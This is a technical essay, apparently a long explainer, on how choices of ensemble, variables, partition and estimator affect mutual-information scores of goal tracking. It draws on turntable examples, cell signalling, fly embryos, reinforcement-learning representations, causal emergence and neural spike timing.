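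But the light that reaches the camera also reaches the computer's casing, where it excites electrons and breaks the occasional chemical bond. Over time, the casing would also carry a lot of information about the location. Flint concluded that knowledge requires information but that information isn't enough, because it may be neither useful nor accessible. Goal-tracking scores have the same problem, because a command sent by radio reaches the walls of the room as well as the receiver.

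One commenter expected the effect to disappear at lower precision, because the information in the casing depends on very subtle differences, while the information in the computer is much more robust. That is plausible for scattered broken bonds, but low precision doesn't always favour the computer. Someone looking at the container with the naked eye could notice a patch of faded paint but would learn nothing from the charges in a memory chip.

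Vikrant Varma, a research engineer at DeepMind, replied that the answer depends on what the analyst knows about everything else that affects the casing. Varma compared the traces to a message encrypted with a random key, as in the two registers above. Someone who knows nothing about the key can learn nothing from the encrypted message. Stray light and heat could act as the key, so the casing would be uninformative to an analyst who was uncertain about them but readable, much like photographic film, to one who knew them well.

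Varma's reply makes the result depend on the choice of ensemble and variables. Other influences can hide the location if they vary and nobody records them, but the information returns once the tester records them or holds them constant. However, stray light is rarely as random as a good key. If the first digit of the key in the register example were always 0, the second register would reveal the first digit of the command and score 1 bit by itself. A real casing would probably also carry some information on its own, so the reply only reduces the problem.

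### Cells measured once or over time

Biologists have measured how much the choice of variables matters in cells. In their experiments, a chemical signal stands in for the goal and the cell's response for the state.

Cheong, Rhee and colleagues (2011), in *Information Transduction Capacity of Noisy Biochemical Signaling Networks*, exposed thousands of mouse cells to different doses of TNF, a protein that triggers inflammation. They then measured proteins in each cell's nucleus that respond to TNF, mainly NF-κB and ATF-2. They reported the channel capacity, which is the highest mutual information that any weighting of the doses can give. This removes one choice from the previous section, the frequency of each goal, and makes it easier to see the effect of the variables:

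| What Cheong and colleagues measured | Information about the TNF dose |
|---|---|
| ATF-2 after 30 minutes | 0.85 bits |
| NF-κB after 30 minutes | 0.92 bits |
| Both after 30 minutes | 1.05 bits |
| NF-κB activity added up over about 10 hours | 1.64 bits |
| Average NF-κB across 14 neighbouring cells | up to 1.8 bits |

At 0.92 bits, a cell can distinguish about two doses, which is little more than detecting whether TNF is present. Measuring ATF-2 as well adds only 0.13 bits, although ATF-2 carries 0.85 bits on its own. Cheong and colleagues attribute this to a bottleneck. Both proteins respond through the same receptors on the cell's surface, so noise there affects both. They calculated that two pathways would together give 1.27 bits without a shared bottleneck and 1.03 bits with one, which is close to the measured 1.05. The 10-hour figure is less certain. It has an error of 0.36 bits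 and was extrapolated from cells with different numbers of copies of a gene whose product glows when NF-κB is active.

The time of measurement can even reverse a ranking. Cheong and colleagues compared normal cells with cells lacking A20, a protein that dampens the response to TNF. After 30 minutes, the normal cells carried more information about the TNF dose, because A20 had kept their resting activity low and so widened the gap between no signal and a strong one. After four hours, they carried less, because A20 had suppressed the strongest responses. Anyone reporting that A20 improves or harms signalling therefore has to state when the response was measured.

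Selimkhanov, Taylor and colleagues (2014), in *Accurate information transmission through dynamic biochemical signaling networks*, followed living cells over time instead of killing and staining them at one moment. They recorded 910,121 cells across three signalling pathways (ERK, calcium and NF-κB). In all three, any single time point gave less than 1 bit of mutual information, and the full time course gave significantly more. The full time course also gave more than summaries such as the height or timing of the peak.

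Selimkhanov and colleagues traced much of the gain from repeated readings to differences between cells. Two cells may respond differently to the same dose because one contains more of some protein, and this affects all of a cell's readings in a related way. In a simulation of the ERK pathway, they varied the amount of one protein by up to 20% and compared two doses. The responses to the two doses overlapped heavily at both 9 and 24 minutes. But when they plotted each cell's two readings against each other, the doses fell on separate curves. The second reading helps in the same way as recording the load on Device A, by accounting for a difference that would otherwise look like noise. They note that cells may not use all of this information.

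The choice of goal variable also matters. In these experiments each cell received a single constant dose. Grabowski, Czyż and colleagues (2019), in *Limits to the rate of information transmission through the MAPK pathway*, simulated the ERK pathway with sequences of pulses as input and found that the transmitted information grew almost linearly with time. *The MAPK/ERK channel capacity exceeds 6 bit/hour* puts the rate above 6 bits per hour. The same pathway transmits only about 1 bit about a constant dose. The two figures are compatible because a sequence of pulses keeps adding new information to transmit, while a constant dose is a single value.

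### Fly embryos read from one gene or four

In a fruit-fly embryo, each cell has to develop according to its position between head and tail. Cells can't detect their position directly, but the levels of certain proteins vary along the embryo. Dubuis, Tkačik and colleagues (2012), in *Positional information, in bits*, measured how much information about position these levels carry. They stained 24 embryos for the proteins of four "gap genes", which help lay out the body plan, and analysed the middle 80% of each embryo's length.

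Hunchback, the most informative of the four genes, carried 2.26 bits about position. Krüppel carried 1.95, Giant 1.84 and Knirps 1.75. These add up to 7.8 bits, but much of the information overlaps, so all four together carried only 4.57 bits by one estimation method and 4.97 by another. The same embryos therefore score about 2 bits or nearly 5, depending on whether the experimenters include one protein or all four. *Scale invariance in early embryonic development* (Nikolić, Antonetti and colleagues, 2023) later put the joint figure at about 4.2 bits.

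The four-gene figure is preferable here because there is evidence that the embryo uses the four gap genes jointly. Dubuis and colleagues found that the four genes together determine position to about 1% of the embryo's length along the whole axis, while any one gene reaches that precision only in small regions. The gap genes control a further set of genes that form stripes across the embryo, and these stripes appear in the same place to within 1% of its length, which is about as precise as the four genes together would allow. Experimenters usually can't make this kind of check on the full time course of a cell's response.

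Even the four genes don't quite provide enough information to identify each cell. The middle of the embryo has a row of about 58 nuclei, so identifying each one would take 5.9 bits. Dubuis and colleagues suggest that the missing information could lie in how errors in neighbouring cells are related, which a single-cell score leaves out. *Neighborhood-informed positional information for precise cell identity specification*, published in 2026, takes neighbouring cells into account.

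Sometimes an extra variable adds no information, which can itself be a useful finding. Embryos from the same mother vary in length by about 4%, so "position" could mean either distance from the head or fraction of the total length. Nikolić and colleagues used the chain rule to write the information that the proteins carry about distance and length together as the information about fractional position plus an extra term. In 301 embryos, the extra term for the four genes was 0.038 ± 0.039 bits. The proteins therefore appear to carry information only about fractional position, with the same pattern stretching to fit a longer embryo.

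### Which information control needs

The embryo's later development gives biologists a way to check their choice of variables. For an artificial agent, the corresponding check is whether the chosen variables contain enough to do the task well. Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, studied this for agents that first compress camera images into a short summary and then learn to act from the summary alone. They call a summary sufficient if it never merges two situations in which the best achievable future reward from some action differs. They compared three quantities that engineers maximise when training such summaries. In the formulas, Z is the summary, A is the action, t is the present step and k is some number of steps ahead:

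- Forward information, I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ), is what the present summary and action reveal about the next summary.
- State-only information, I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ), leaves out the action.
- Inverse information, I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ), is what a later summary reveals about the action, given the present one.

Rakelly and colleagues proved that maximising forward information gives a sufficient summary for any reward that depends only on the state. The other two objectives can fail to give one even when maximised.

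Their counterexample for state-only information has four states and two equally likely actions. Two of the states lead to the same pair of next states, and the action decides which one follows. Without the action, these two states give the same prediction, so a summary can merge them without doing worse on the objective. But the agent needs a different action in each state to reach the reward, and with the merged summary it earned half of the best possible return.

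In the counterexample for inverse information, the summary merges two states that require opposite actions, although an observer could still identify every action from the states before and after it. The agent again earned half of the best return. Requiring the summary to predict the immediate reward as well doesn't fix this, because the merged states can have the same immediate reward.

Rakelly and colleagues tested these results in a simple video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained the summaries on 50,000 steps of random play. Summaries trained on inverse information captured the fruit's position poorly because the agent cannot control the fruit, and agents that relied on them learned more slowly and ended with lower scores. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit. Because a single action sets the gripper, its present state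 does not predict its future state, and the summary trained on state-only information identified whether it was open with about chance accuracy. An agent using that summary could do no better than move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. Summaries trained on forward information worked in both versions, and adding distracting coloured circles to the background increased their advantage.

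Like the box beside the turntable, the fruit lies outside the agent's control, but the agent's success depends on it. A tester who records only what a system controls may therefore miss whether the system did its job. Rakelly and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose summary omits the colour of a traffic light because the car can't change it.

A summary that maximises forward information retains everything that is predictable, even if it is irrelevant to the task. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that any summary sufficient for every task must contain at least as much information as the smallest one that maximises forward information. If that is right, a tester can safely measure less only after deciding which tasks matter.

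## Choosing how finely to divide the states

Even after settling the goals, the conditions and the variables, a tester who reads only where the turntable stops must decide which stopping positions count as different. The tester could record each of the 16 positions separately, or only which half of the circle the turntable stopped in. Merging positions can never raise the score, but it can lower it by an amount that depends on which positions are merged. The drop is far larger for some devices than for others.

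### What a coarser reading loses

Let f be the rule that replaces each stopping position with the cell it falls in. If the cells are the two halves of the circle, f(5) is "first half". The data-processing inequality is the theorem that no such rule can increase the information about the command:

I(G;f(S)) ≤ I(G;S)

The proof applies the chain rule from the previous section to the position and its cell, taking them in each order:

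I(G;S,f(S)) = I(G;S) + I(G;f(S)|S)

I(G;S,f(S)) = I(G;f(S)) + I(G;S|f(S))

Anyone who knows the position also knows the cell, so I(G;f(S)|S) is zero. Setting the two right-hand sides equal then gives

I(G;S) − I(G;f(S)) = I(G;S|f(S))

Conditional mutual information is never negative, which proves the inequality. The equation also gives the size of the loss, which is the information the exact position would still provide about the command to someone who already knew the cell. A partition loses nothing if, within each cell, knowing the exact position doesn't help to guess the command. The same inequality holds for a reading that adds random errors, such as a blurry photograph, as long as the blur doesn't itself depend on the command.

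Suppose the tester groups Device A's positions into eight pairs (0–1, 2–3 and so on), and the turntable stops at 4 or 5. Both positions are equally likely, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains about where it stopped. The command was 4 with probability one half, and 3 or 5 with probability one quarter each. A command of 3 means the turntable overshot to 4, and a command of 5 means it stopped at 5, but a command of 4 leaves both positions possible. Learning the command therefore removes that bit of uncertainty half of the time, or 0.5 bits on average. Grouping the positions discards this information, so Device A's score falls from 3 to 2.5 bits.

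### Two devices at five resolutions

Device B stops at a random position in the same half of the circle as the command. Here are its scores beside Device A's, with all 16 commands equally likely:

| How the tester divides the positions | Highest possible score | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 single positions | 4 bits | 3 bits | 1 bit |
| 8 pairs | 3 bits | 2.5 bits | 1 bit |
| 4 blocks of four | 2 bits | 1.75 bits | 1 bit |
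| 2 halves (0–7 and 8–15) | 1 bit | 0.875 bits | 1 bit |
| Even and odd positions | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |

For Device A, a command leaves the cell uncertain only if an overshoot would cross a boundary. This is the case for one command in two with pairs, one in four with blocks and one in eight with halves. With halves, H(f(S)) is 1 bit and H(f(S)|G) is 1/8 of a bit, so the score is 0.875 bits. With even and odd positions, every overshoot crosses a boundary, so the device stops on an even position half of the time whatever the command, and the score is 0.

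The halves and even/odd partitions each have two cells of eight positions, yet Device A scores 0.875 bits with one and 0 bits with the other. The number of cells only sets the maximum possible score. Knowing that the positions were divided into two cells is therefore not enough to interpret a score, since 16 positions can be divided into two cells in 32,767 ways. If any number of cells is allowed, there are more than ten billion partitions.

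The data-processing inequality applies only when one partition results from merging cells of the other. Merging pairs gives blocks and merging blocks gives halves, so the score can't rise at either step. Even/odd doesn't result from merging pairs, so the inequality doesn't determine which of those two scores higher.

These points apply to the goal as well as the state. If the tester also records commands only as "first half" or "second half", Device A's score drops from 0.875 to 0.66 bits, because the record no longer shows which commands were close to a boundary.

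Device B's score doesn't drop when the tester reads only halves, because its position within a half is random. So Device A leads by 3 bits to 1 at full resolution, but Device B leads by 1 bit to 0.875 when the tester reads halves. Both rankings are correct. Device A is better for someone who needs a part to arrive under a drill, and Device B is better for someone who only needs it on the correct side of a dividing wall. Some comparisons hold for every partition. Device D never misses, so it gets the highest possible score in every row of the table, and no way of merging positions puts A or B ahead of it.

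Device B's lead also depends on where the boundaries are. If the tester moves both boundaries by one position, so that the cells are 1–8 and 9–0, Device B's score falls from 1 bit to 0.46 bits. If the tester moves them by four positions instead, the score falls to 0, because a command in either half of the circle is then equally likely to produce a stop in either cell. Device A scores 0.875 bits wherever the boundaries are, because it works the same way in every part of the circle.

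### Misplaced boundaries in chaotic systems

Physicists have studied the same problem in chaotic systems, which they often simplify by recording only whether a measurement is above or below a threshold. Bollt, Stanford and colleagues (2000) worked out the effects of misplacing the threshold in *Validity of threshold-crossing analysis of symbolic dynamics from chaotic time series*.

Their main example is the tent map, a rule that turns a number x between 0 and 1 into a new one, 1 − 2|x − ½|. It doubles x if x is below ½, and doubles the gap between x and 1 if x is above ½. Applying the rule repeatedly gives a chaotic sequence. If an observer writes a each time the number is below ½ and b each time it is above, the infinite string of letters identifies the starting number, and every string can occur. Physicists call a partition "generating" if the symbols preserve the dynamics in this way.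 *The Symbolic Partition of Chaotic Flows Based on Ordinal Patterns* (2026) describes finding a generating partition as the field's theoretical ideal.

Bollt and colleagues used topological entropy, the rate at which the number of possible strings grows with their length. Topological entropy limits mutual information. The starting number determines the string, so the information that n letters carry about the starting number equals their entropy, which can't exceed the logarithm of the number of possible strings. With the threshold at ½, topological entropy is ln 2, or 1 bit per step. It is zero with the threshold at 0 or 1, because the observer then writes the same letter at every step.

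Bollt and colleagues calculated the entropy for 1,024 thresholds and found that it went up and down as the threshold moved, with many flat stretches. It didn't decline steadily, even though a misplaced threshold makes some pairs of starting numbers indistinguishable and moving it further from ½ affects more pairs. They traced the rises and falls to individual strings. For example, the string abbba can occur when the threshold is 1/8 below the middle, can't occur at 3/16 below, and can occur again at 1/4 below, where a different path produces it. So moving a boundary closer to the right place can make the reading less informative.

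They found similar behaviour in the Hénon map, a two-dimensional chaotic system, and in measurements of the Belousov–Zhabotinsky chemical reaction. Mathematicians conjecture that the Hénon map's generating partition follows a zigzag curve, which no single straight threshold would match. *Memorial for Dr. Erik Bollt* (2026) describes how Bollt approximated the generating partition step by step, instead of guessing it, using a system's unstable periodic orbits (paths that repeat exactly but that the system leaves after the slightest disturbance).

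Even among generating partitions, the choice can affect the results. Jackson, James and colleagues (2023), in *Information Anatomy on Partition Space*, point out that the entropy rate, the average new information per measurement, is the same for all generating partitions, so a finer instrument doesn't change it. But this rate has two parts, one that affects future measurements and one that doesn't, and their sizes depend "quite dramatically" on which generating partition the observer uses.

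### Measures that rise at coarser levels

Some researchers report that a system's causal information goes up when they describe it more coarsely, which seems to contradict the data-processing inequality. The best-known example is the theory of causal emergence, developed by the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and others. It originally used a measure called effective information, which is the mutual information between a system's current state and its next state if one were to set the current state to each possible value equally often.

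Hoel (2016), in *When the map is better than the territory*, gives an example with four states. Three of them shuffle at random among themselves, so each leads to any of the three with probability 1/3. The fourth always leads to itself. If the analyst sets all four equally often, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, which gives 2 bits of entropy. In three quarters of the runs the next state is a random choice among three, with an entropy of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Effective information is therefore

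2 − ¾ × 1.58 ≈ 0.81 bits

Merging the three shuffling states into one cell leaves two cells, each of which always leads to itself. If the analyst sets the system to each cell equally often, effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description appears to contain 0.19 bits that the detailed one lacks.

But the analyst has changed the inputs as well as the partition. Setting four states equally often means starting in the merged cell 75% of the time. Setting two cells equally often means starting there 50% of the time, with a probability of 1/6 for each of its three states. Calculating both levels under both sets of inputs separates the two changes:

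| How often the analyst sets each state | Four states | Two cells |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four states 1/4 of the time | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Each of the two cells 1/2 of the time | 1 bit | 1 bit |

With the inputs fixed, the partition doesn't change the score, because the three states it merges all behave alike. The whole rise in the score comes from resetting the ensemble, much as Device D's score rises from 0.86 to 4 bits when a tester replaces the factory's commands with equally frequent ones.

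Hoel acknowledges that choosing a coarser model can "warp" the distribution of interventions, and compares this to an engineer choosing a code to suit a noisy telephone line. The most information that any distribution of interventions can give is the channel capacity, which Cheong and colleagues reported for biological cells. In the four-state example the capacity is 1 bit, which is reached by using the two coarser cells equally often but not by using the four states equally often.

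The gap can be much larger than 0.19 bits. If seven states shuffle and an eighth stays put, effective information is about 0.54 bits for the eight states and still 1 bit for two cells. As the number of shuffling states grows, effective information in the detailed description tends to zero. A coarser description can also score higher when the system is deterministic. Effective information for one deterministic network of six logic gates rises from 2.43 bits to 3, because in the detailed description many different states lead to the same next state. Hoel also counts leaving states out of the model as a kind of coarse description. In one example with eight states, six jump to any of the eight at random and two stay put. Restricting the analysis to the two reliable states raises effective information from 0.63 bits to 1.

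### Objections and the second version of the theory

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the argument a "normalization issue" in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*. He wrote that the rise disappears if the coarse inputs have to follow from the detailed ones, because anyone who knows the detailed state can then work out the coarse one. He also noted that the proof of the data-processing inequality makes the same assumption. Hoel (2021) replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that the criticism reflected a misunderstanding of the theory.

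*Engineering Emergence* (Jansma and Hoel, 2025) gives the fullest defence of resetting the inputs. Jansma and Hoel argue that, to find out what a light switch does, an experimenter compares "up" with "down" without weighting the two by the number of atomic arrangements that correspond to each. In effect, they run a separate randomised trial at each scale. This seems right for testing a light switch, and I(G;S) for the switch should use whatever frequencies suit the switch. But it doesn't justify the comparison between levels, because the two trials use different sets of runs. A difference between their results could come from either the runs or the level of description, and in the four-state example it comes entirely from the runs.

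*Causal Emergence* (2022), a critique from the California Institute of Technology, also objects to the averaging. Setting a system to a coarse state is ambiguous if the detailed states inside it have different effects. Its example is total cholesterol. If the two types of cholesterol had opposite effects on heart disease, the effect of raising the total would depend on the mixture. Hoel's definition gives a definite answer by always using equal shares of the detailed states, but the critique calls this choice "entirely ad hoc". This matters in practice because the theory does merge states that behave differently. In another of Hoel's eight-state examples, effective information rises from 0.81 bits to 1 bit when seven states are merged into one. Yet one of the seven never leads to two particular states, while another leads to the first of those two in one run out of seven and to the second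 in two out of seven.

*Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, adds that the result can depend on whether states are merged before or after letting time pass. Suppose state 1 always leads to state 2, state 2 to state 3, and state 3 to itself. After two steps the system is certain to be in state 3. If states 1 and 2 are merged and weighted equally, the merged cell leads to state 3 half of the time, so the coarse model gives only a 75% chance of reaching state 3 within two steps. This mismatch does not depend on resetting the inputs between levels, and it would remain a problem even if everyone agreed on the ensemble.

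Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that the first version needed equal inputs to detect emergence, and that a theory shouldn't depend on that assumption. The new version replaces effective information with a measure built from two quantities. Determinism is high when each state has few possible successors, and specificity is high when different states lead to different successors. For a description with n states,

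determinism = 1 − H(next|present)/log₂ n

specificity = H(next)/log₂ n

The new measure is determinism plus specificity minus 1, which equals the mutual information between the present and next state divided by log₂ n. The old measure was the mutual information itself.

This change makes the rise less dependent on the inputs. In the four-state example, the ratio is 0.81/2 ≈ 0.41 for the detailed description. For two cells, it is 1 if the analyst resets the inputs and 0.81 if the analyst keeps them fixed. So Hoel is right that the new version can find emergence without a reset. But with fixed inputs, only the share of the maximum rises. The number of bits stays at 0.81 while the maximum falls from 2 to 1. Device A shows a similar pattern in the earlier table. As the tester moves from single positions to pairs, blocks and halves, its score falls from 3 bits to 0.875, but its share of the maximum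 rises from 75% for single positions to 83% for pairs and 87.5% for both blocks and halves.

The two readings can rank the same descriptions differently, as an example from Jansma and Hoel shows. A system with six states has a ratio of 0.63. Grouping the states into three well-chosen pairs raises the ratio to 0.84, while another partition into three cells lowers it to 0.13. But the six-state description has about 1.63 bits, and the well-chosen pairs have about 1.33. Someone who wants each distinction to be reliable would prefer the pairs, and someone who wants as much information as possible would keep all six states.

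Jansma and Hoel compare every partition of small systems (there are 4,140 for eight states) and credit each one only with its gain over the best of the finer partitions that lead to it. In a system with one starting state, two states that form a cycle and two final states, only five of the 52 partitions get any credit, and the largest share goes to the division into start, cycle and end. This looks like a promising way to find structure, though the examples so far are small and Jansma and Hoel assume they already know every transition probability.

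Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, examined more than a dozen measures from philosophy, statistics, psychology and other fields, and found cases of emergence in all of them. This is good evidence that emergence isn't peculiar to the first measure, but it occurs partly because many of the measures use the probability that a cause produces its effect, and a broader effect is easier to produce. Device A reaches the commanded position in 50% of runs, the commanded pair in 75%, the commanded block in 88% and the commanded half in 94%, yet the information it gives about the command falls at each step.

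*Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) still resets the inputs by giving the coarse states equal probabilities at every scale, then giving equal probabilities to the detailed states within each one. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) separates coarse-graining from intervention. It applies coarse-graining to ordinary distributions of states and treats interventions as part of the definition of effective information. A goal-tracking score needs the same separation. If a tester reports that a system scores higher on broad goals than on detailed ones, the reader needs to know whether both scores came from the same runs.

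### Renaming the states

The analyst's choice of names for the states doesn't affect the score, as long as different states have different names. Such a renaming f is one-to-one, so its inverse recovers S from f(S). The data-processing inequality then applies in both directions, so S and f(S) have the same score. For example, sixteen positions give the same number of bits whether they are labelled in degrees, in radians or with sixteen different colours.

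Because of this invariance, the score can't distinguish a device that always meets its goal from one that always misses it in the same way. Device C always stops exactly opposite the commanded position. Device D would appear to do the same if someone renumbered its stopping positions by adding 8 and wrapping round, so both devices score a perfect 4 bits, although Device C never meets its goal. Recording only which half the device stops in doesn't help, because Device C then scores the maximum of 1 bit while always stopping in the wrong half. Any measure that distinguished the two devices would have to depend on which state counts as success for each command, and so would change if someone renamed the states without renaming the goals.

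Renaming the states can also change the score if someone uses the names to draw boundaries. Suppose an engineer renumbers the turntable so that the eight even positions come first and the eight odd ones after them. Device A still scores 3 bits at full resolution. But a tester who divides the positions into halves by number now separates the even positions from the odd ones, and the score with halves falls from 0.875 bits to 0. Changing the scale of a measurement can similarly move a boundary. Two bins of equal width for loads between 1 and 100 kilograms meet at 50.5 kilograms on a linear scale and at 10 on a logarithmic one.

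### Continuous states

An analyst can avoid the choice by using the turntable's finest partition, but a turntable that could stop at any angle would have no finest partition. The general definition of mutual information covers this case. Lessa (2020), in *Entropy and dimension of disintegrations of stationary measures*, states it as the supremum over all finite partitions of the possible pairs of values, meaning the smallest number that none of the resulting figures exceeds. He also cites a 1959 theorem by Roland Dobrushin, which shows that any sequence of ever finer partitions approaches this number, provided that it eventually captures every distinction. Two analysts could therefore start with different cells, refine them differently and still approach the same number.

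That is about as much independence from the analyst as one could ask for, once the ensemble and the variables are fixed. But the number can be infinite. Suppose a turntable can be set to any angle, all equally likely, and always stops exactly at the angle set. If the tester reads both the set angle and the final angle to the nearest degree, there are 360 cells and the score is log₂ 360 ≈ 8.5 bits. Reading to a tenth of a degree gives 11.8 bits, and each further halving of the cell width adds another bit, without limit.

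The supremum is also infinite for a nearly seized turntable that moves exactly a millionth of the commanded angle, because its stopping position still identifies the command. The supremum therefore can't distinguish a perfect turntable from a nearly useless one. Limiting the commands to 16 keeps the score finite, since it can't exceed H(G), but then both turntables score 4 bits. Researchers face the same difficulty when they measure information inside neural networks that compute continuous values without noise.

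Noise usually makes the supremum finite. Consider a slider on a long straight track, with commands that follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with variance v. Each time, it misses by a random amount that also follows a bell curve, with variance w, and is independent of the command. The stopping point then has variance v + w. The continuous version of entropy for a Gaussian variable is ½ log₂(2πe × variance), so

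I(G;S) = ½ log₂[2πe(v + w)] − ½ log₂(2πew) = ½ log₂(1 + v/w)

If the signal-to-noise ratio v/w is 15, the score is 2 bits. Halving the typical error quadruples the ratio to 60 and adds nearly one more bit. A coarse reading can lose information. For example, recording only whether the command and the stopping point are each left or right of the centre reduces the score from 2 bits to about 0.6. Because of the physical noise, making the cells narrower adds almost nothing once they are much narrower than the typical error.

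But the limit depends on the other two choices, so it is no more natural than they are. Spreading the commands over a longer stretch of track increases v, and recording another variable can reduce w. Recording the load did so for the version of Device A that overshoots only when it carries a heavy load.

### Timing nerve impulses

Neuroscientists have argued for decades about how precisely to record the timing of nerve impulses, or spikes. A neuron's spikes are nearly identical, so they can convey information only through their number and timing. Counting spikes in long intervals loses most of the timing, which shorter intervals preserve.

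Nemenman, Lewen and colleagues (2008), in *Neural Coding of Natural Stimuli*, tested this on H1, the motion-sensitive fly neuron. Previous experiments had found that timing to about 2 milliseconds mattered in H1, but the laboratory images may have moved unnaturally fast. The team therefore took their fly outdoors, to the kind of woodland where they had caught it, and rotated it on a motor along a path modelled on natural flight. To measure the noise, they repeated one five-second stretch of motion 100 times and compared the responses.

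They then analysed the spikes in windows of 25 milliseconds, roughly the time a fly takes to act on what it sees. Counting spikes in bins of less than a millisecond, instead of once per window, doubled the information about the motion. About 30% of that increase came from shrinking the bins from 2 milliseconds to half a millisecond or less. They estimated this gain at almost one bit per window, which would let the fly distinguish twice as many paths of motion.

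This was a surprise because the motion was slow. It stayed similar for about 55 milliseconds at a time, and 99.9% of its power was at frequencies below 30 cycles per second. An experimenter who chose the bins to suit the speed of the stimulus would have missed much of the information. To see what the fine timing conveyed, Nemenman and colleagues also took responses that looked identical in 2-millisecond bins, with one spike in each of two neighbouring bins, and examined them in 0.2-millisecond bins. Different gaps between the two spikes went with clearly different motions, some changing direction once and others continuing one way for longer or reversing twice.

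Shorter bins can't reduce the true information, so a rise was expected. The important findings are the size of the rise and the evidence that the added information concerns real features of the motion. The result shows what an observer with a very precise clock could learn from H1. The experiment didn't test whether the fly's muscles respond to differences of half a millisecond.

The experiment also did not find a natural limit where finer timing stops helping. The recording equipment had timing errors of 0.05 to 0.1 milliseconds, which may explain some of the levelling off at the finest resolution. Some of the apparent noise came from measurable changes in the light between repetitions as clouds passed, because certain spikes came earlier when it was brighter. Controlling the light more tightly would have reduced the noise and could have made even shorter bins worthwhile.

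Shorter bins also require more data. With bins of 1 millisecond, a response lasting 30 milliseconds becomes a string of 30 ones and zeros, and about a billion such strings are possible. No experiment on a live fly could record enough responses to estimate the frequency of each string directly.

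## Estimating the score from samples

The scores for Devices A to D came from known probabilities. An engineer testing a real turntable has only a list of runs, and must estimate the score from how often each pair of command and stopping position came up. The partition affects both the true score, as the previous section described, and how far the estimate is likely to be from it. Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, in *Estimating Mutual Information*, make the same distinction for continuous quantities, between the error from sorting values into cells and the error from using frequencies in place of probabilities. Collecting more runs reduces only the second error.

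### Errors from too few runs

The simplest method, the plug-in estimator, puts the observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information as if they were the true probabilities. The result is usually too high. Suppose a broken turntable stops at a random position regardless of the command. Its true score is 0, but in 200 runs some positions will, by chance, follow some commands more often than others, and these coincidences push the estimate above 0.

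The average size of the error follows from the entropies. Chance makes observed frequencies more uneven than the true probabilities, so plug-in entropy tends to be too low. For a variable with m possible values and N runs, it is too low by about (m − 1)/(2N) nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, and equals about 1.44 bits.) Mutual information equals H(G) + H(S) − H(G,S), so errors in the first two entropies lower the estimate and the error in the joint entropy raises it. Adding them up and converting to bits gives

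average error ≈ (joint cells − goal cells − state cells + 1) / (2N ln 2)

Here "joint cells" means the pairs of goal and state that can occur. *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information* (2026) derives the formula for the case where every pair can occur.

The broken turntable has 256 joint cells, so with 200 runs the formula gives an error of 225/277, or 0.81 bits. Device B can reach only eight positions after each command, which makes 128 joint cells and an error of 0.35 bits. Device A has 32 joint cells and an error of less than 0.01 bits. Here are the average estimates that the formula predicts from 200 runs at four resolutions, with the true scores in brackets:

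| How the engineer divides the stopping positions | Broken turntable | Device B | Device A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 single positions | 0.81 bits (0) | 1.35 bits (1) | 3.00 bits (3) |
| 8 pairs | 0.38 bits (0) | 1.15 bits (1) | 2.50 bits (2.5) |
| 4 blocks of four | 0.16 bits (0) | 1.05 bits (1) | 1.75 bits (1.75) |
| 2 halves | 0.05 bits (0) | 1.00 bits (1) | 0.88 bits (0.875) |

Device B's true score is the same in every row, but its estimate rises by about a third as the cells get finer. An engineer who saw only the estimates might conclude that Device B's exact position gives information about the command. Device A's estimates also rise, but its true score, unlike Device B's, depends on the partition.

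The formula is a first approximation and is too low when there are few runs per cell. At full resolution, the exact average estimates are about 0.92 bits for the broken turntable and 1.42 bits for Device B. The engineer also may not know how many joint cells there are. In 200 runs, the broken turntable produces only about 139 of its 256 possible pairs, and counting just those would lead the engineer to subtract 0.39 bits instead of 0.92. Subtracting the score of shuffled data can subtract too much, because shuffling Device A's commands spreads its runs over all 256 cells and creates an error that the original data didn't have.

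Neuroscientists have the same problem when they estimate how much information neurons carry about a stimulus. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that the error grew with the number of table cells and shrank as the true information rose, because informative responses are concentrated in fewer cells. It also warns that measuring two neurons together produces a larger error than measuring either alone, so the pair can appear to carry information that neither neuron has. Similarly, if an engineer records an irrelevant random number from 1 to 16 along with Device A's position, the true score stays at 3 bits, but the average estimate from 200 runs rises to about 3.6 bits.

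Better corrections can greatly reduce the amount of data needed. In one simulation in *A toolbox for the fast information analysis*, the plug-in estimate needed about 100 trials of each stimulus for every possible response, while two corrected estimates needed about three. With 16 commands and 16 positions, that would be roughly 25,600 runs for the plug-in estimate and 770 for the corrected ones.

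Such corrections help little once almost every run falls in a cell of its own. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, estimated the entropy of strings of simulated coin tosses from 1,000 samples. The estimates were accurate for strings of up to about seven tosses. For longer strings they were too low and levelled off near 10 bits, although 20 fair tosses have an entropy of 20 bits. They levelled off there because a plug-in estimate of entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of samples, and log₂ 1,000 is about 10.

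### Nearest neighbours and trained networks

Kraskov and his co-authors avoid fixed cells by using distances between runs. Take the slider on a straight track from the previous section, and plot each run as a point, with the command on one axis and the stopping place on the other. For each point, the method finds the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, where the distance between two points is the larger of their differences on the two axes. It then counts how many other runs had a command within that distance, n_G, and how many had a stopping place within it, n_S. The estimate in nats is

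I(G;S) ≈ ψ(k) + ψ(N) − average of [ψ(n_G + 1) + ψ(n_S + 1)]

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to the natural logarithm for large numbers. If the slider ignores its commands, runs with similar commands stop all over the track. The method then has to go a long way to find a neighbour that is close on both axes, so both counts are large and the estimate is low. If the slider obeys, the same few runs are close on both axes and the estimate is high.

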